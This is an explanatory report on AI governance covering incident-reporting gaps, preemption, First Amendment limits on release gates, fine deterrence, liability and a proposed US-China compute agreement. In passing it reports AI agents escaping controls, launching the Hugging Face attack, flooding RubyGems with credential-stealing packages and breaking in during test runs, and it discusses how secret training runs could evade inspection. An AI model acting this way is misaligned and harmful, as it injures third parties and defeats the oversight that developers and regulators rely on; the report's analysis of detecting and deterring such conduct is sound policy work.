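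SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report many serious incidents. LawAI notes that a developer has to report a loss of control or a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and no one was hurt, the law would not require a report. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI proposes that developers report every autonomous cyberattack or escape from their controls, even if it does no harm.

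The Trump administration wants fewer state AI rules. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration also lobbies legislatures directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February it told Utah's Senate that a Republican bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate.

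Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption, but an executive order cannot. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker state laws. Industry still wants uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group warned that conflicting state requirements would be especially expensive for small companies.

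A single federal standard would be cheaper to follow, but any mistake in it would apply nationwide. If federal law set only a minimum, California could require reports of near misses even when Congress did not. Companies would probably then follow the stricter rule everywhere, since they offer the same models in every state.

### Challenges in American courts

A federal brake imposed without a new law would probably fail in court. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a law before an agency could require approval for AI models. They point to the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. The news outlet SAN reports that a company that lost access has already challenged the Fable 5 order on similar grounds, suing the government over what the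 export-control law covers.

Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, is a smaller obstacle. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company has a stronger claim if officials revoke its permit than if it has only applied for one. In an emergency, courts often let the government act first if a prompt hearing follows. Anthropic says the Fable 5 letter gave no reasons and set no date for a hearing, which would make the order harder to defend.

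The least settled question is whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech extends to AI models. The closest precedent concerns strong encryption, which the US government classified as a munition in the early 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but would have had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech.

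An appeals court panel agreed in 1999 that the restrictions were unconstitutional. According to SAN, the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never finished the rehearing, because the government had loosened its rules. Bernstein's victory therefore does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher add that the appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine.

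Model weights resemble object code in that nobody can read billions of numbers and understand an idea from them. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, also sees no reason to protect the distribution of weights automatically. Text that people create with a model probably counts as speech, so a law that restricts models because they can hack computers is legally safer than one that restricts them because of the opinions in their answers.

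If courts protected weights as speech, a release gate would become a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher think judges would still allow an approval scheme with adequate procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to carry the burden of proof. Applied to AI, this standard could rule out cautious schemes that let an agency block a model indefinitely by not answering or that require the developer to prove its model is safe.

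A ban on publishing research would be even harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher see a possible precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which makes sensitive nuclear research secret.

Even a valid power can fail in court if officials use it to punish criticism. In Anthropic's other lawsuit, a federal judge in California concluded that the Pentagon had probably retaliated against the company for its views. A brake with published criteria would make a retaliation claim harder to win, because officials could show that they treated every developer alike.

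### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is larger than what it gains by breaking the rule:

chance of detection and punishment × penalty > gain

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $300 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model a month early. If the developer has a 20% chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $1.5 billion to deter it.

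The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Fines for defying an order for a year could reach $7.3 billion. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual revenue rate near $70 billion, about ten times that amount. The revenue figure is unconfirmed and is a rate at one moment, not a full year's income.

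The table shows how long a company with that revenue would take to earn enough to pay each maximum fine. It assumes that a euro is worth a dollar and that the company's turnover in the previous year was €20 billion.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 7.5 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, one day of an ordinary violation | $2 million | 15 minutes |
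| AI Kill Switch Act, one day of defying an order | $20 million | 2.5 hours |
| EU AI Act | €600 million | About 3 days |

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover in the previous year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover grew from €20 billion to €70 billion in a year, its maximum fine would be €600 million, rather than the €2.1 billion it would be if based on the current year's turnover.

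Anyone can check whether a public model is still available, so a company that defies an order to shut one down will almost certainly be caught. The fine then only has to exceed the profit from continuing. If a model brings in $100 million a day and $30 million of that is profit, a fine of $20 million a day would still leave the company $10 million. A court could also order the company to comply and punish executives who refused, which would probably deter them more than the fine.

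To penalize a secret violation, regulators have to discover it, prove it and win in court. If their chances of success at these stages are 50%, 60% and 80%, the company pays in 24% of cases, and the EU's €600 million fine has an expected cost of €144 million. Doubling the chance of discovery would deter as much as doubling the fine, and would not require a new law.

The EU's experience with online platforms suggests that large fines are rare. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings under its Digital Services Act since April 2023 but has fined only three companies, between €120 million and €550 million each. Critics call the Commission hesitant, but it says that its decisions must survive in court and that it would rather improve services than punish companies. It recently dropped one case against Facebook and Instagram after their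 owner, Meta, made concessions.

Negotiated improvements may work for a social network, where officials can correct a harmful feature later, but they are less suitable for published model weights, which cannot be recalled. Fines also fail to deter a developer that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead, because the gain may exceed any fine it could pay. For such a model, officials need the power to prevent training or release.

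### Finding out about a breach

Incident reports are the way for regulators to detect problems with the fewest resources, but they work only if developers recognise when they must file one. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, disrupted critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. LawAI explains that "property" appears to mean physical objects, so a strict reading would exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding.

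OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but not an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

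A company may also find an incident only when it looks for one. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 of its test runs after the Hugging Face attack. An outside auditor who read 1,000 of these runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the three. Auditors therefore need software that searches every record.

Employees may notice violations that an audit misses. If 50 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to 22%. The AI Office has set up a reporting channel for whistleblowers. In the United States, Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has remained in a House committee since May 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. Wiblin nevertheless sees signs that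 such protections could win enough votes to override a veto.

LawAI suggests rewarding companies that report their own violations, as aviation regulators do. By the deterrence formula, if a company that hides a violation has a 24% chance of paying the full fine, it can expect to save money by reporting only if the reduced fine is less than 24% of the full amount. To keep the discount from encouraging carelessness, regulators could offer it only to companies that report quickly and fix the cause.

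### Liability and competition as alternatives

Some people would rather rely on lawsuits and competition than on brakes. A developer that must pay for the damage its models do has a reason to prevent it, and often knows better than an official which precautions work. Customers can also leave a developer whose models are unreliable. No agency has to approve models, so a cautious or politically biased official cannot hold back a useful one.

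In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. He found that liability works less well when a company cannot pay for the full harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit. Both conditions could apply to the worst dangers from AI. If a terrorist made a virus with a model's help, the victims might never learn which model was used.

A limit on what a company can pay also weakens its reason to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could spend $10 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The precaution would reduce the expected damage to society by $20 billion. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $5 billion. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it.

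Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careful developers less, but no insurer could cover a loss of that size alone. Competition does not solve the problem either, because customers choose a model that is useful to them, while much of the damage may fall on others. For example, Hugging Face could not have avoided the July attack by changing its AI supplier.

Above all, a court that awards damages after a pandemic or a permanent loss of control acts too late to save the people who died, if it can act at all. Liability is a reasonable main safeguard against limited harms that courts can trace and companies can afford, but for irreversible harms it has to be combined with a power to act beforehand. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, takes this approach in a roadmap that Lau and colleagues describe, which combines liability rules with incident reporting and a government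 power to halt dangerous models.

### How much time a national brake buys

A country that stops its own developers gains roughly the time that developers elsewhere need to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might reach the same level in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

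Open-weight models could shorten this time, because anyone in any country can build on them. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average on its Capabilities Index. If this lag still holds, a country that blocks a dangerous model may have about three months before an equally capable one can be downloaded.

Epoch's estimate does not measure how dangerous a model is. Open-weight models could be close behind on general tests but further behind in hacking or biology. The estimate also leaves out models that developers keep for internal use. If American companies have unreleased models three months ahead of their public ones, the true lag is six months. The estimate does not compare countries either, since developers in both the United States and China publish weights.

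A lag also doesn't show how fast the followers would move if the leader stopped. Some of them train on the outputs of the leader's models or copy its published methods. If that accounts for half their progress, they would take 12 months to close a six-month lag. But a leader that pauses may lose researchers to foreign rivals, which would speed those rivals up.

Chip controls can lengthen the lag, but the United States has applied them inconsistently. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues cite. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. The department did not address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres until November.

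### An agreement between the United States and China

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could continue to use existing models.

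As in the plan for a hardwired pause, governments would first have to find the existing chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% efficiency, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore do a small training run secretly, but would need many hidden groups of chips to train a prohibited model quickly.

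At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could replace some inspections. The United States and China could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other, so neither would have to trust an international body completely.

Repeated inspections can expose a secret training run even if each one will probably miss it. If each monthly inspection has an independent 20% chance of exposing the run, a 12-month run has a 93% chance of discovery and a six-month run has a 74% chance. But these odds apply only to sites that inspectors visit. A facility missing from their list could operate until an intelligence agency or whistleblower exposed it.

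Better algorithms would weaken any compute limit, including this one, so the agreement would also restrict some AI research. Inspectors would find this research harder to detect than chips, because a few researchers could test a new idea on a small computer. In the United States, such restrictions would also face the First Amendment's strict test for bans on publishing research.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up America's technological lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry. They also concede that the political will does not exist yet. Each government may suspect that the other will use the agreement to catch up. The United States might hesitate most, because it is ahead and so has more to lose from a halt.

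A recent smuggling investigation shows how hard it can be to track chips. US officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, over suspicions that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department did not impose export restrictions on the company until 23 November. A treaty would need faster enforcement, although China would then be helping to find the chips instead of trying to obtain them.

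### Keys held by other states

Under Scher and colleagues' plan, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. If both had to consent before anyone could raise the training limits, either could keep the halt in place indefinitely. This veto would protect each country from a hasty decision by the other, but it may also deter them from joining. A right to leave after a notice period would make the agreement easier to accept. The period would have to be long enough for the other country to respond, but too short for the departing one to gain a decisive lead in secret.

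The European Union already holds a limited key, in that it can keep an American model off its own market but cannot stop the model from running in the United States. The American government has more control over European access, as the worldwide Fable 5 shutdown showed. In practice, using a frontier American model in Europe depends on the developer and two governments, although none of them has agreed to a joint procedure.

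Two countries could share control more formally when a developer runs its model in a data centre abroad. The host country controls the building and its electricity, while the developer's home country could control the chip licences or a share of the key to the weights. Either country could then stop the model at that site. This arrangement would not restrain copies elsewhere, and the developer could avoid an uncooperative host by moving its work to another country.

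A foreign keyholder also needs evidence to judge a model. The United States might refuse to share its classified cyber tests with China, or even with an ally, because the tests could reveal software flaws that American agencies exploit. Without them, the foreign government would have to accept the American assessment or refuse consent without evidence. It might also withhold consent to win a trade dispute.

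States could limit these conflicts by sharing control only over decisions to publish model weights. Other countries have the strongest claim to a say in those decisions, because published weights can reach every country and no government can recall them. A neutral third state could break ties.
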